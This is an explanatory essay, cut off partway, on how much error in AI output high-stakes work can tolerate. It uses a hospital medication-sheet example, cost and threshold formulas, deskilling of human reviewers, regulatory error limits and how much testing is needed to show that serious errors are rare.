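# How much error in AI output is acceptable for high-stakes work, and how declining quality or skill goes unnoticed

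## What counts as good enough, and why decline can stay hidden

People use AI systems to summarise records, draft letters, read scans and write software, and the systems sometimes make mistakes. How much error is acceptable depends on the work, on who checks the output before anyone acts on it, and on whether the checking still works after months or years in which the AI has usually been right. The two questions are therefore how much error a given use can tolerate and how anyone would notice if the AI system, or the people checking it, had got worse.

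Suppose that an AI system drafts documents in a hospital, and that 2% of its drafts contain a material error, meaning one that would change what a reader believes or does. In an internal summary of a staff meeting, such an error sends somebody to the wrong room or has a colleague asking what the meeting decided, which wastes a few minutes. In the medication instructions that patients take home, the same 2% rate means that one sheet in fifty has a wrong dose, leaves out a warning, or has "daily" where the doctor meant "weekly", a mistake that can be fatal with some drugs.

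The 2% is the *error rate*, the share of outputs that contain an error under a stated definition of error. The same drafts will have a higher error rate if every clumsy phrase counts as an error than if only wrong doses do. *Severity* is how much harm an error does if nobody corrects it. *Error tolerance* is the highest rate and severity of error at which using the system is still justified for a given purpose. Because tolerance depends on the purpose, "how accurate is it?" has no useful answer until somebody says what the drafts are for. Tolerance also depends on the alternative to using the system. Pharmacists who write every sheet by hand make errors too, and a hospital short of pharmacists may otherwise send patients home with no sheet.

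The medication sheets are a *high-stakes use*, meaning that an uncorrected error can cause serious or irreversible harm. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) quotes a radiation oncologist on such work: "There are no undo buttons in this field."

In practice, a pharmacist would read each sheet before it went out. The *catch rate* is the share of AI errors that a human or automated check finds and corrects, and the *residual error* is what remains after checking and reaches the patient. A mediocre system with a careful reader can leave less residual error than a better system whose drafts nobody reads closely, so a hospital that knows only the error rate can't tell how many errors reach its patients.

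An error rate is also an average, so it can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose two systems each get 2% of medication sheets wrong. One makes scattered minor errors, such as misspelling a clinic's name or getting a follow-up date wrong by a day. The other is nearly flawless except for patients with failing kidneys, for whom it lists the full dose of drugs their bodies cannot clear. A reviewer grading the prose might well prefer the second system. Average quality is a reasonable way to choose a system for meeting summaries, but for medication sheets the hospital has to ask what the worst plausible error is and who would receive it. A small sample of drafts may not show this, because it may not include a single kidney patient.

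### Three things that can get worse

The AI's output can decline, for instance because the supplier changes the underlying model or the hospital starts to prescribe drugs that the system handles badly. This is called *silent degradation* if it sets off no alarm and can't be detected from any single draft. The pharmacist's attention can also decline. She could still spot a wrong dose, but she reads the next sheet less closely because the last several hundred were fine. Her ability can decline too, so that she no longer finds the error even when she reads closely.

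People easily confuse the last two. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) distinguishes reviewers who defer to the machine from reviewers whose competence has deteriorated, because the two have different problems. A pharmacist who knows the doses but has stopped checking them will gain little from a refresher course on dosing, while one who has forgotten them will not be helped much by being told to check more carefully. Deference of this sort is part of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the machine did not flag. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) describes both forms in clinicians, who may overlook a problem because no alert appeared or give up a correct judgement because the system advised something else.

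All of these declines are hard to see, partly because the errors look plausible. A sheet with the wrong dose reads as smoothly as one with the right dose. Asking the system to explain itself may not help much because, as Greengrass points out, somebody has to check the explanation too. Polished output can also hide gaps in a person's understanding. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) mentions a second-year hospital resident who had a "flawless" AI-generated note but struggled, when asked directly, to explain the reasoning in it.

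Decline can also stay hidden because most outputs are right. A pharmacist who signs every sheet without reading it will be correct forty-nine times in fifty, so she will see almost no sign in her daily work that she has stopped checking. She also can't tell from one bad sheet whether the error rate is still 2% or has doubled. She may not feel less confident, either. Tsim and colleagues cite recent work in which people got worse at detecting AI errors as they relied on AI more, while their confidence did not fall.

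Harm often comes late. The patient takes the wrong dose for weeks, feels ill, and sees a different doctor, who may reasonably blame the disease. The hospital records no error unless somebody goes back to the sheet that gave the dose.

Loss of ability is the hardest decline to see, because work done with the tool hides it. Ehsan and colleagues spent a year with 42 staff, among them radiation oncologists, physicists and administrators, in a hospital system that had introduced AI for planning cancer radiotherapy. Planning was 15% faster, measures of the radiation dose improved, and staff reported more confidence. Despite these results, after a few months some staff were saying things like "My intuition is rusting", and one specialist admitted to approving plans too quickly. The study used interviews, workshops and sessions in which clinicians thought aloud as they worked, so it is better evidence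 that they noticed a loss than of how large it was.

Gan and Gan argue that a single measurement taken while the tool is present cannot distinguish a person who is learning from one who is losing the skill, because both do well. Greengrass adds, from research on learning, that the effort that makes a task harder in the moment can also help people retain what they learn, so help that removes the effort may improve today's result but leave people having learned less. Sometimes the loss becomes visible only when the tool is gone. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had worked with automated software, not AI, for more than a decade. When they lost the software, they turned out to have forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

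### Bainbridge's argument

These problems predate AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process may enlarge the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. People still cite the paper in arguments about automation.

The argument starts with designers, who tend to regard operators as unreliable and so automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the designers may have given little thought to supporting the person who has to do them. The operator's job is mostly to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

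Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skill fades without use. Bainbridge says that a formerly expert operator who has spent years watching a machine may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a plant works by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practice doesn't replace that. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone answering an alarm doesn't have that time. The alarm also means that something unusual has gone wrong, so an operator who is out of practice needs more skill than on an ordinary day.

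Monitoring an automatic system is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. They can make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A worse difficulty is that the company installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and now asks the operator to confirm that it is doing the job well. If the computer takes more into account than a person can, and works faster, the operator can judge only whether the result seems acceptable.

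An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, which keeps the readings normal until the problem can no longer be corrected. Bainbridge called this "camouflage" and wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She recommended that operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift or, failing that, practice on simulators, though she noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

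Bainbridge's argument only partly applies to a pharmacist checking a stack of medication sheets. She was concerned with processes in which trouble can develop within seconds or minutes, and she allowed that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A pharmacist can put a doubtful sheet aside and look the drug up. One error in fifty is also far more frequent than the faults a plant operator waits for. But her point about practice applies well, because a pharmacist who no longer writes the sheets must still recognise the wrong one. Her point about judging by appearances does too, since AI drafts nearly always look acceptable. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research from 2024 arguing that generative AI reproduces Bainbridge's ironies by moving office workers from producing content to verifying it.

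Gan and Gan use an economic model to show that even a carefully managed organisation can end up in the position Bainbridge describes. In the model, human reviewers and an automated checker look for the same errors. As the checker improves, extra human skill adds less while the checker is working, so an organisation that weighs its costs pays for less practice and its reviewers lose skill. In their numerical illustration, the organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors on ordinary days, against 86.8% with the weakest. When the checker first fails, the organisation with the best one detects only 21.5%, against 75.0% for an organisation with a less informative checker. These figures come from chosen assumptions, not from any workplace, and Gan and Gan accept that some tools make expert judgement more valuable.

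### Deskilling and never-skilling

*Deskilling* is losing a skill through disuse, which can happen even to a pharmacist with twenty years' experience. *Never-skilling* is failing to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it, which is a risk for a trainee who has only ever approved AI drafts. Writers on medical education often add *mis-skilling*, in which a learner picks up the AI's mistakes as if they were correct.

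The word "deskilling" has two senses, which causes some confusion. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) first defines it as a reduction in the skill that a task requires, then applies it to the erosion of clinicians' own reasoning. A job may come to need less skill while the people in it keep all of theirs. The danger arises when people lose a skill that the job still needs.

Never-skilling is probably the harder of the two to detect. A hospital could, in principle, compare the experienced pharmacist's work with her own earlier work, but the trainee has no earlier work to compare and no memory of having done better. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises the same concern about current AI agents,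 whose users may never build the knowledge they would need to step in. According to *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), the gap stays hidden until a genuinely new problem requires judgement that nobody in the organisation has had to develop.

In *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, a July 2026 news article, Cottingham reports that there is little data on how often this happens and that studies often seem to conflict: a much-cited colonoscopy study points to deskilling, while radiology residents who read X-rays with AI made fewer errors. An educator Cottingham interviewed called the evidence so far "sparks of signal", which seems about right.

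### When losing a skill does no harm

Some skills are not worth keeping. Few people can still do long division quickly, and hardly anyone seems worse off for it. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a philosophy conference abstract, accepts that there seems to be nothing wrong with a pocket calculator or a robot vacuum cleaner. Its concern is with losing the capacities that human autonomy depends on, such as making informed decisions about one's own life and taking part in democratic decisions. On this view, some skills are worth protecting even if the machine that could replace them never fails.

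For most professional skills, the test is more practical. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) argue in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* that losing a skill matters less as AI grows more reliable, and that how much it matters depends on how likely the AI is to fail, for how long, and what alternatives people would have. The hospital can wait if the drafting system goes down for an hour, but if it goes down for a week and no pharmacist can write a safe sheet, patients go without one. Gan and Gan would also consider how long retraining takes, because training that begins after the failure can't protect anybody until it is finished.

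Unlike a calculator, whose error rate is so close to zero that nobody checks its sums, the hospital's AI gets 2% of its drafts wrong. The hospital therefore employs a pharmacist to read the drafts and find the errors, using her knowledge of drugs and doses. Her skill is needed every day, not only when the system fails. If it fades, more errors get through even though the AI performs exactly as before. The argument that nobody needs the skill therefore holds only where the AI's errors would be tolerable without a human check and people could still cope with an outage or an unfamiliar case.

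People can still let some skills go. The pharmacist can probably forget how to lay out an instruction sheet, provided she can recognise a dangerous dose. An example from the National Education Policy Center illustrates the same distinction. Inuit hunters who adopted rifles and snowmobiles still had to understand the land to travel over it, but satellite navigation let a traveller reach a destination knowing almost nothing about the route or the environment.

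Gan and Gan think that an organisation can preserve its ability to check work without preserving every task through which people learned to do so. They think simulations or set exercises may be enough, but that this has to be tested for each task. Some regulators require practice in skills they have decided are still needed. An American airline pilot may not serve without having made at least three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type in the past 90 days. A licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and one who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming.

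## Working out how much error a use can bear

The hospital with the AI-drafted medication sheets can send the drafts out unread, have a pharmacist check them first, or go back to having a pharmacist write the sheets. To choose, it can estimate what each option costs per sheet, counting the work and the harm from errors that reach patients.

Let *p* be the AI's error rate and *L* the average loss, in dollars, from an error that nobody corrects. If we ignore the AI's running costs, an unread draft costs *pL* on average. A check costs *r* and catches a share *d* of the errors (the catch rate), so a checked draft costs *r* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. A pharmacist who writes the sheet herself spends time worth *h* and makes errors at a rate *q*, so her sheet costs *h* + *qL*.

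Suppose the AI gets 2% of sheets wrong and the pharmacist gets 1% wrong. Checking an AI sheet costs $20 of her time and catches 80% of the AI's errors. Writing one herself costs $60.

| Option | Cost per sheet | If an error costs $100 | If an error costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked AI | *pL* | $2 | $1,000 |
| Checked AI | *r* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* | $20.40 | $220 |
| Pharmacist alone | *h* + *qL* | $61 | $560 |

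An error in a meeting summary might cost $100, and checking for it would be a waste because the hospital would spend $20 to avoid $1.60 of expected loss. If an error costs $50,000, which is not high for a serious overdose, checked AI is clearly the cheapest option. Checking pays once the expected loss it avoids, *pdL*, exceeds its cost, *r*. Here that happens when an error costs more than $1,250.

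The same calculation gives the error tolerance. If each error costs $50,000, unchecked AI costs as much as the pharmacist at an error rate of 1.12%, and checked AI does at 5.4%. So the hospital could accept nearly five times as many errors in the drafts if somebody checks them, but only if that person catches 80% of the errors.

If the catch rate falls below 46%, checked AI becomes worse than the pharmacist alone. In general, the break-even catch rate is 1 − *q*/*p* − (*h* − *r*)/(*pL*). The last term shrinks as errors become more harmful, so for very harmful errors the break-even rate approaches 1 − *q*/*p*, which is 50% here. At that rate, checking reduces the AI's error rate to the pharmacist's own. The example assumes an 80% catch rate, and experiments are needed to find out whether real reviewers come near it.

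Now suppose that the pharmacists lose skill. After some years they catch only 40% of the AI's errors, and when they write sheets unaided they get 2% wrong, not 1%. Checked AI now costs $620 a sheet and the pharmacist alone $1,060. Each checked sheet costs nearly three times what it did at the start, and more than the $560 a sheet cost before the hospital had the system. A manager who compared only the two current figures would miss this and conclude that the AI was a better buy than ever, since its advantage has grown from $340 to $440. The hospital can't go back to $560, because its pharmacists are no longer that good. If the AI is down for a week, having them write the sheets is slightly worse than sending out AI drafts unread would have been. The hospital should therefore measure *q* before it introduces the system, and keep the figure.

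### Who pays for the check

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a fuller version of this comparison, in which a worker who catches an error has to redo the task, which takes time and may go wrong again. This rework adds only about $9 to the $220 in the hospital example, but it would add more than $150 if the AI were wrong on 35% of sheets.

Their main point is that checking can be worthwhile for the institution but not for the worker. The pharmacist does the checking, while most of the loss from an error falls on the patient and the hospital. If an error would cost her the equivalent of $1,000 in embarrassment and paperwork, checking saves her $16 for $20 of effort, so she would sign the sheet unread if she thought only of herself. At $1,300, checking would save her $20.80, and she would do it. Huang and colleagues prove that abrupt switches are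 a general feature of such choices, and that a tiny difference in a worker's ability to spot errors can also cause one. Real pharmacists care about their patients and don't calculate like this, but the model shows that oversight can collapse, and may do so all at once, without anyone being lazy or biased.

The hospital could also reduce the amount of checking by reading only the doubtful drafts. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) estimated how much people would need to review in six kinds of financial document work, using four AI models and allowing errors in at most 1% of the extracted items after review. If a tool didn't state its confidence, people would have to review everything. If it cited its sources and stated its confidence, they could review only the least confident 49%, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 set-ups when Ahuja tested the cut-off on new cases. Having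 the tool also check its own work reduced the share to 44%, but this took 2.3 times as long as the plain tool, and errors stayed within the limit in only 16 of 20 set-ups. This is a small study by one author, mostly on synthetic documents and without human reviewers.

Whether reading only half the drafts is worthwhile again depends on *L*. Skipping 51% of the checks would save the hospital $10.20 a sheet. If an error costs $2,000, that saving is worthwhile as long as the skipped drafts contain less than about a third of all errors, but if an error costs $50,000, the limit falls to 1.3%. Ahuja's tools don't seem able to sort drafts that well, since their stated confidence scored 0.63 at telling right items from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

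### How sure is sure enough

These costs are averages over all sheets. Often somebody has estimated the probability for the case at hand, and whoever is deciding needs to know how high it must be before acting on it.

Medicine has had a formula for this since 1975, when the American doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a cost-benefit analysis of treatment decisions. They asked how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat a patient who may not have it. Let *B* be the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and *H* the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. If the probability of disease is *P*, treatment brings an expected benefit of *PB* and an expected harm of (1 − *P*)*H*. The two are equal at the threshold

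*P*ₜ = *H*/(*B* + *H*) = 1/(1 + *B*/*H*).

If a drug does nine times as much good to the sick as harm to the healthy, the doctor should give it whenever the probability of disease is above 10%. If the drug is dangerous and the illness is mild, the doctor should be nearly certain that the patient has the disease before giving it.

Pauker and Kassirer later derived two thresholds for cases in which the doctor can order a test first, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). She withholds treatment below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one. The medication sheets have the same structure, with the pharmacist's check in place of the test. If an error costs $50,000, the hospital should release a draft unread only if its chance of being wrong is below *r*/(*dL*), which is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Above that, the draft is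 worth checking, until the chance exceeds 5.4% and the pharmacist might as well write the sheet herself.

Doctors have not used the formula much. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, say this is because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from those at which doctors actually treat. They think this is partly because people misapplied the formula, for example by counting a blood clot both as the disease and as the outcome that treatment should prevent. The formula also did not explicitly include how patients weigh benefits against harms. In their version, doubling the weight a patient gives to the harms of treatment doubles the threshold. The hospital's sum has the same problem, since a hospital may set *L* lower for a wrong dose than the patient would.

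Chow's rule, named after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, applies similar reasoning to a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and declining to answer costs *c*. If the probability of the likeliest category is *P*, answering costs 1 − *P* on average, so the classifier should answer only if

*P* > 1 − *c*.

With *c* = 0.2, the AI should answer only when *P* is above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that whether *P* is 88% or 96% then makes no difference, so a system can follow the rule without knowing the exact probability. For unchecked medication sheets, declining means passing the job to a pharmacist, which costs $560, while an error costs $50,000. That makes *c* 0.0112, so the AI should answer only when it is more than 98.88% likely to be right.

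Trustworthy probabilities are hard to get. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. One alternative it describes is to cap the share of cases the system may decline and minimise the cost of errors within that cap. This might suit a hospital with a fixed number of pharmacists and no good estimate of *L*.

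A language model can be given the threshold in its instructions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling models to answer only if they are more than *t* confident, and scoring 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and minus *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong one. Answering then has a positive expected score exactly when the chance of being right exceeds *t*, so this is Chow's rule with *t* = 1 − *c*. A threshold of 90% means a penalty of 9 points, and the hospital's 98.88% would mean about 88. The scheme treats all errors as equally bad. According to the paper, the penalty would ideally reflect the real harm, but this is impractical for a general test because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

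Models do not necessarily follow such an instruction. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested it on twelve versions of four small open models. At a 75% threshold, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made almost no difference, so the models were reacting mainly to the permission to abstain. Moon also cites a test of four frontier models that declined more often as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they still scored worse than a model that declined everything.

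Training can probably improve this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports a method that lets users set the target and largely preserves a model's other abilities. The hospital could also use separate software to hold back any draft whose confidence score is below the threshold. Moon found that this worked less well when the scores had been calibrated on a different set of questions, so the hospital would have to calibrate them on its own sheets.

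### What the sum leaves out

A single figure for *L* treats every error as if it caused the average loss. Suppose two systems each get 2% of sheets wrong. If every error in the first costs $100, the average loss is $2 a sheet. If 1.9% of sheets in the second contain a $100 error and 0.1% contain a $500,000 error, the average loss is $501.90 a sheet. The hospital can account for this difference by splitting errors into kinds, giving each kind its own error rate, catch rate and loss, and adding up *p*(1 − *d*)*L* over all of them.

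Catch rates differ between kinds of error as much as losses do. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) makes this point about AI-drafted court filings. A lawyer can look up a citation to see whether the case exists, but if the draft omits the ruling that decides the matter, nothing on the page shows that it is missing, and the lawyer can find the omission only by redoing the research. A missing warning on a medication sheet is the same kind of error. Suppose half of the AI's errors are omissions, and the pharmacist catches 10% of those and 80% of the rest. Her overall catch rate is then 45%, and checked AI costs $570 a sheet, slightly more than the pharmacist alone. She could find more omissions by independently working out what each sheet should contain, but then a check costs nearly as much as writing the sheet.

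Average error rates also don't show who bears the errors. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, note that developers can usually train many models that are equally accurate overall but wrong about different people. A job applicant whom one model rejects might have got an interview under another. They suggest retraining a model several times, finding the people on whom the versions disagree, and telling whoever uses the system, so that a human can review those cases.

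Adding up expected costs assumes that a gain in one place makes up for a loss in another, which may not be true when the harm is irreversible. Suppose that an error costs $5,000 and nobody is available to check the AI's work. The expected cost is $100 a sheet for unchecked AI and $110 for the pharmacist. Over 10,000 sheets, the AI saves $100,000 and gives 100 more patients a wrong sheet. That may be acceptable if those patients only have to make another trip to the pharmacy. If a few of them die, the savings don't make up for it, least of all to them. The hospital can try to put a high enough price on a death, as governments do when they decide which roads to make safer, or it can set a limit on fatal errors and compare costs only among the options that stay under it. Because deaths can't be undone, the hospital also has a reason to wait for evidence and introduce the system later.

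The sum also leaves out whether errors happen together. If 100 hospitals each send out 100 sheets a day and the errors are independent, a 2% error rate means about 200 wrong sheets every day, scattered over many drugs and wards. If all 100 hospitals instead use one model that makes no errors on 49 days out of 50 and gets every sheet wrong on the fiftieth, the average error rate is still 2%, and the expected harm is the same if each error is equally harmful. But 10,000 patients with wrong instructions on one day would overwhelm emergency departments that can easily treat a handful, so each error would probably do more harm. Real cases will be less extreme, such as a model that mishandles one drug at every hospital. An advantage of shared errors is that once somebody finds one, the supplier can correct it for everyone.

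### Compared with whom

A natural standard is that the AI and its checker together should make serious errors no more often than the person who does the work now. This is stricter than the cost comparison, in which savings on labour can offset the cost of extra errors. In the hospital example, it requires a catch rate of at least 50%, compared with 46% under the cost comparison.

It is not obvious which person an AI should be compared with. The average pharmacist makes more errors than a good one on a quiet morning, and few hospitals know either rate. If a hospital keeps updating the baseline while its pharmacists lose skill, the standard gets easier to meet every year. Sometimes there is no person to compare with, because nobody does the work now. Williams cites an estimate that low-income Americans get inadequate help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems, and for many of them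 a language model is the only help available. Requiring it to be as good as a lawyer compares it with help they can't get. But a court may sanction them if they cite a case the model invented, so some help can be worse than none.

Some would require the AI to be clearly better than the human. There are decent reasons for a margin: the estimates are uncertain, one model's errors can affect many people at once, and the public may be less forgiving of machines, which surveys can measure. Requiring half the pharmacist's error rate would raise the necessary catch rate from 50% to 75%. The argument against a margin is that if a hospital rejects a system that is slightly better than its current staff because it isn't twice as good, some patients will suffer errors that the system would have avoided.

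An absolute limit on error does not depend on who did the work before. American law now sets one for SNAP, the programme that helps poor households buy food. Starting in October 2027, states will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more, as Chohlas-Wood (2026) explains in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*. The limit is the same whether a clerk or a computer made the mistake. The rate is overpayments plus underpayments as a share of all benefits, so a large error counts for more than a small one. Errors of $56 or less did not count in the 2024 fiscal year.

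The SNAP rule also shows a weakness of such limits, because a rise in the error rate from just under 6% to 6% can cost a large state hundreds of millions of dollars, though hardly any more households have received the wrong amount. Some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme, which would hurt the people it is meant to help. Chohlas-Wood's simulations suggest it would be better to have AI flag suspicious entries for staff to check before payment. In the simulations, choosing cases by statistical risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining the scores with AI flags. But they assume that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the documents, and nobody has shown that it can.

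For most errors, "no worse than the human" seems the most sensible of these standards, as long as the human baseline dates from before the AI was introduced. Errors that would be intolerable whoever made them also need an absolute limit.

### How engineering and law set limits

Engineers have long experience with absolute limits. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. Under the standard, engineers start with how often a harm is tolerable and calculate from that how often the safety system may fail. Suppose the pressure rises dangerously once every five years, and the plant's owner decides that an explosion is tolerable once in 1,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in every 200 times the plant needs it.

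The standard groups such requirements into four *safety integrity levels*. A system at level 1 must fail on fewer than one in ten demands, and each further level is ten times stricter, so a level 4 system must fail on fewer than one in 10,000. A limit of one in 200 falls in level 2. For systems that work continuously, the limits are per hour and range from one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours at level 1 to one in 100 million at level 4.

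The standard does not cover human reviewers, but the same measure can be applied to them. A pharmacist who catches 80% of the AI's errors misses one in five, and a safety device that failed that often when needed would not qualify even for level 1.

Aviation has the best-known limit. American and European regulators expect any failure that would destroy a large airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they take to mean about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this number roughly from past accidents. There had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have a hundred potential failures of this kind, so they allowed each a hundredth of that rate. The limit for less severe failures is one in ten million hours if they are "hazardous"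 and one in 100,000 if they are "major".

In addition, no single failure can be allowed to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A hospital could apply the same rule to its medication sheets. If the same AI model both writes and checks them, one flaw can cause an error and also keep the check from catching it.

Neither field relies on such numbers for software. They apply well to parts that wear out or break at random, but a bug is there from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. For software, IEC 61508 and the aviation rules instead require stricter development and testing methods the more harm a failure could do. AI models are software too, but an error rate as high as one in fifty is easy enough to measure. Showing that errors are as rare as one in a million takes far more testing.

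The European Union's AI Act sets no numerical limit on error. In the European Commission's published text, Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. Frohnapfel and colleagues note that the act does not define accuracy and that the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and on the generally acknowledged state of the art. This flexibility makes some sense for a law that covers everything from recruitment software to medical devices, but it could also let a poor system qualify when every available system is poor.

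The act's rules on human oversight are similar. Under the European Commission's text of Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Providers must also enable the people overseeing a system to stay aware of automation bias. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anybody acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and asylum. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a provider could presumably comply even if reviewers miss most of them.

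Neither article applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for many systems, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the act lists, such as education, employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

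One reason for the delay is that the technical standards meant to turn words like "appropriate" into requirements an engineer can test are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest.

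### Precision that nobody has

An obvious objection is that nobody knows these numbers. Williams reviewed the rules and guidance on AI in New York's courts and found that they repeatedly call for evidence that does not exist, such as error rates for particular tools. Studies of legal AI have measured how often certain tools failed at one point in time, but not how serious the failures were or how easily a lawyer would catch them. So *p* is uncertain, and *d* and *L* are guesses. Writing them to two decimal places makes them look like measurements, and a manager may trust the result more than "we don't know".

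Even careful measurements contain mistakes. Ahuja found that one of the study's own answer keys was wrong, so two models had lost marks for correct answers while a third got a perfect score by making the same mistake as the key. The limits can also be a matter of opinion. Ahuja required 99% accuracy, along with tests of consistency, citations and confidence, and says these requirements reflect one practitioner's view. Of 72 combinations of model, task and set-up, 57 got everything right in a single demonstration and 32 met the requirements.

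The hospital doesn't need precise numbers, only to know which side of a threshold it is on. An error in a meeting summary could cost $50 or $500 and the decision would be the same, because checking isn't worthwhile until an error costs $1,250. When an error costs $50,000, checking is better than not checking as long as the pharmacist catches more than 2% of the errors, so a rough estimate is enough there too. The choice between checked AI and the pharmacist alone is less certain because it changes at a catch rate of 46%, so the hospital should put its effort into measuring that rate. It can't avoid deciding, because if it sends the sheets out without naming an acceptable error rate, it accepts whatever rate they have.

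This reply works for common errors but less well for rare and terrible ones. A $500,000 error adds an average of $500 to the cost of each sheet if it happens once in 1,000 sheets, and $50 if it happens once in 10,000. That difference can decide whether the hospital should use the system, and a trial on a few hundred sheets is too small to distinguish the two rates. The hospital would then do better to treat the result as unknown and not use the AI for drugs that could kill someone until there is more evidence.

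## How much testing shows that serious errors are rare

Suppose the hospital tries its AI on 300 medication sheets, and the pharmacists who grade them find no error that could kill anyone. In a trial of this size, the pharmacists would find no such error 74% of the time if the AI makes one per 1,000 sheets on average, and 97% of the time if it makes one per 10,000.

To find how many clean sheets the hospital would need, let *p* be the rate of serious errors. If the sheets are independent, the chance that *n* of them contain no serious error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual approach is to find the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

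(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 95% confidence, 300 error-free trials show only that the error rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 error-free trials, and showing that it is below one in 100,000 takes 300,000.

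"95% confidence" means that a system at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty. The probability that this particular system is below the limit need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the hospital had reason to believe before the test.

A good system can easily fail such a test. If the AI really makes one serious error in 10,000 sheets, it is ten times better than a limit of one in 1,000, but it will still make at least one serious error in 26% of 3,000-sheet trials. After one error, the limit is the value of *p* at which one error or none would happen 5% of the time:

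(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

This gives *p* ≈ 4.74/*n*, so one error in 300 sheets raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

| Serious errors found | Upper limit on the rate | Trials to show a rate below 1% | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/*n* | 300 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/*n* | 474 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.30/*n* | 630 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.51/*n* | 1,051 | 1,051,000 |

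The hospital should choose *n* before it starts. If it plans to check 300 sheets but adds 174 more when it finds exactly one error, a system with a true error rate of 1% gets two chances to pass, and does so about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

### Two arguments from 1993

Some industries need far lower failure rates than this, such as aviation's one in a billion per flight hour. Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot show that complex software fails so rarely.

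Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails. Even with 10,000 copies running day and night, testers would wait an average of 114 years for one failure, which is too few to estimate the failure rate well.

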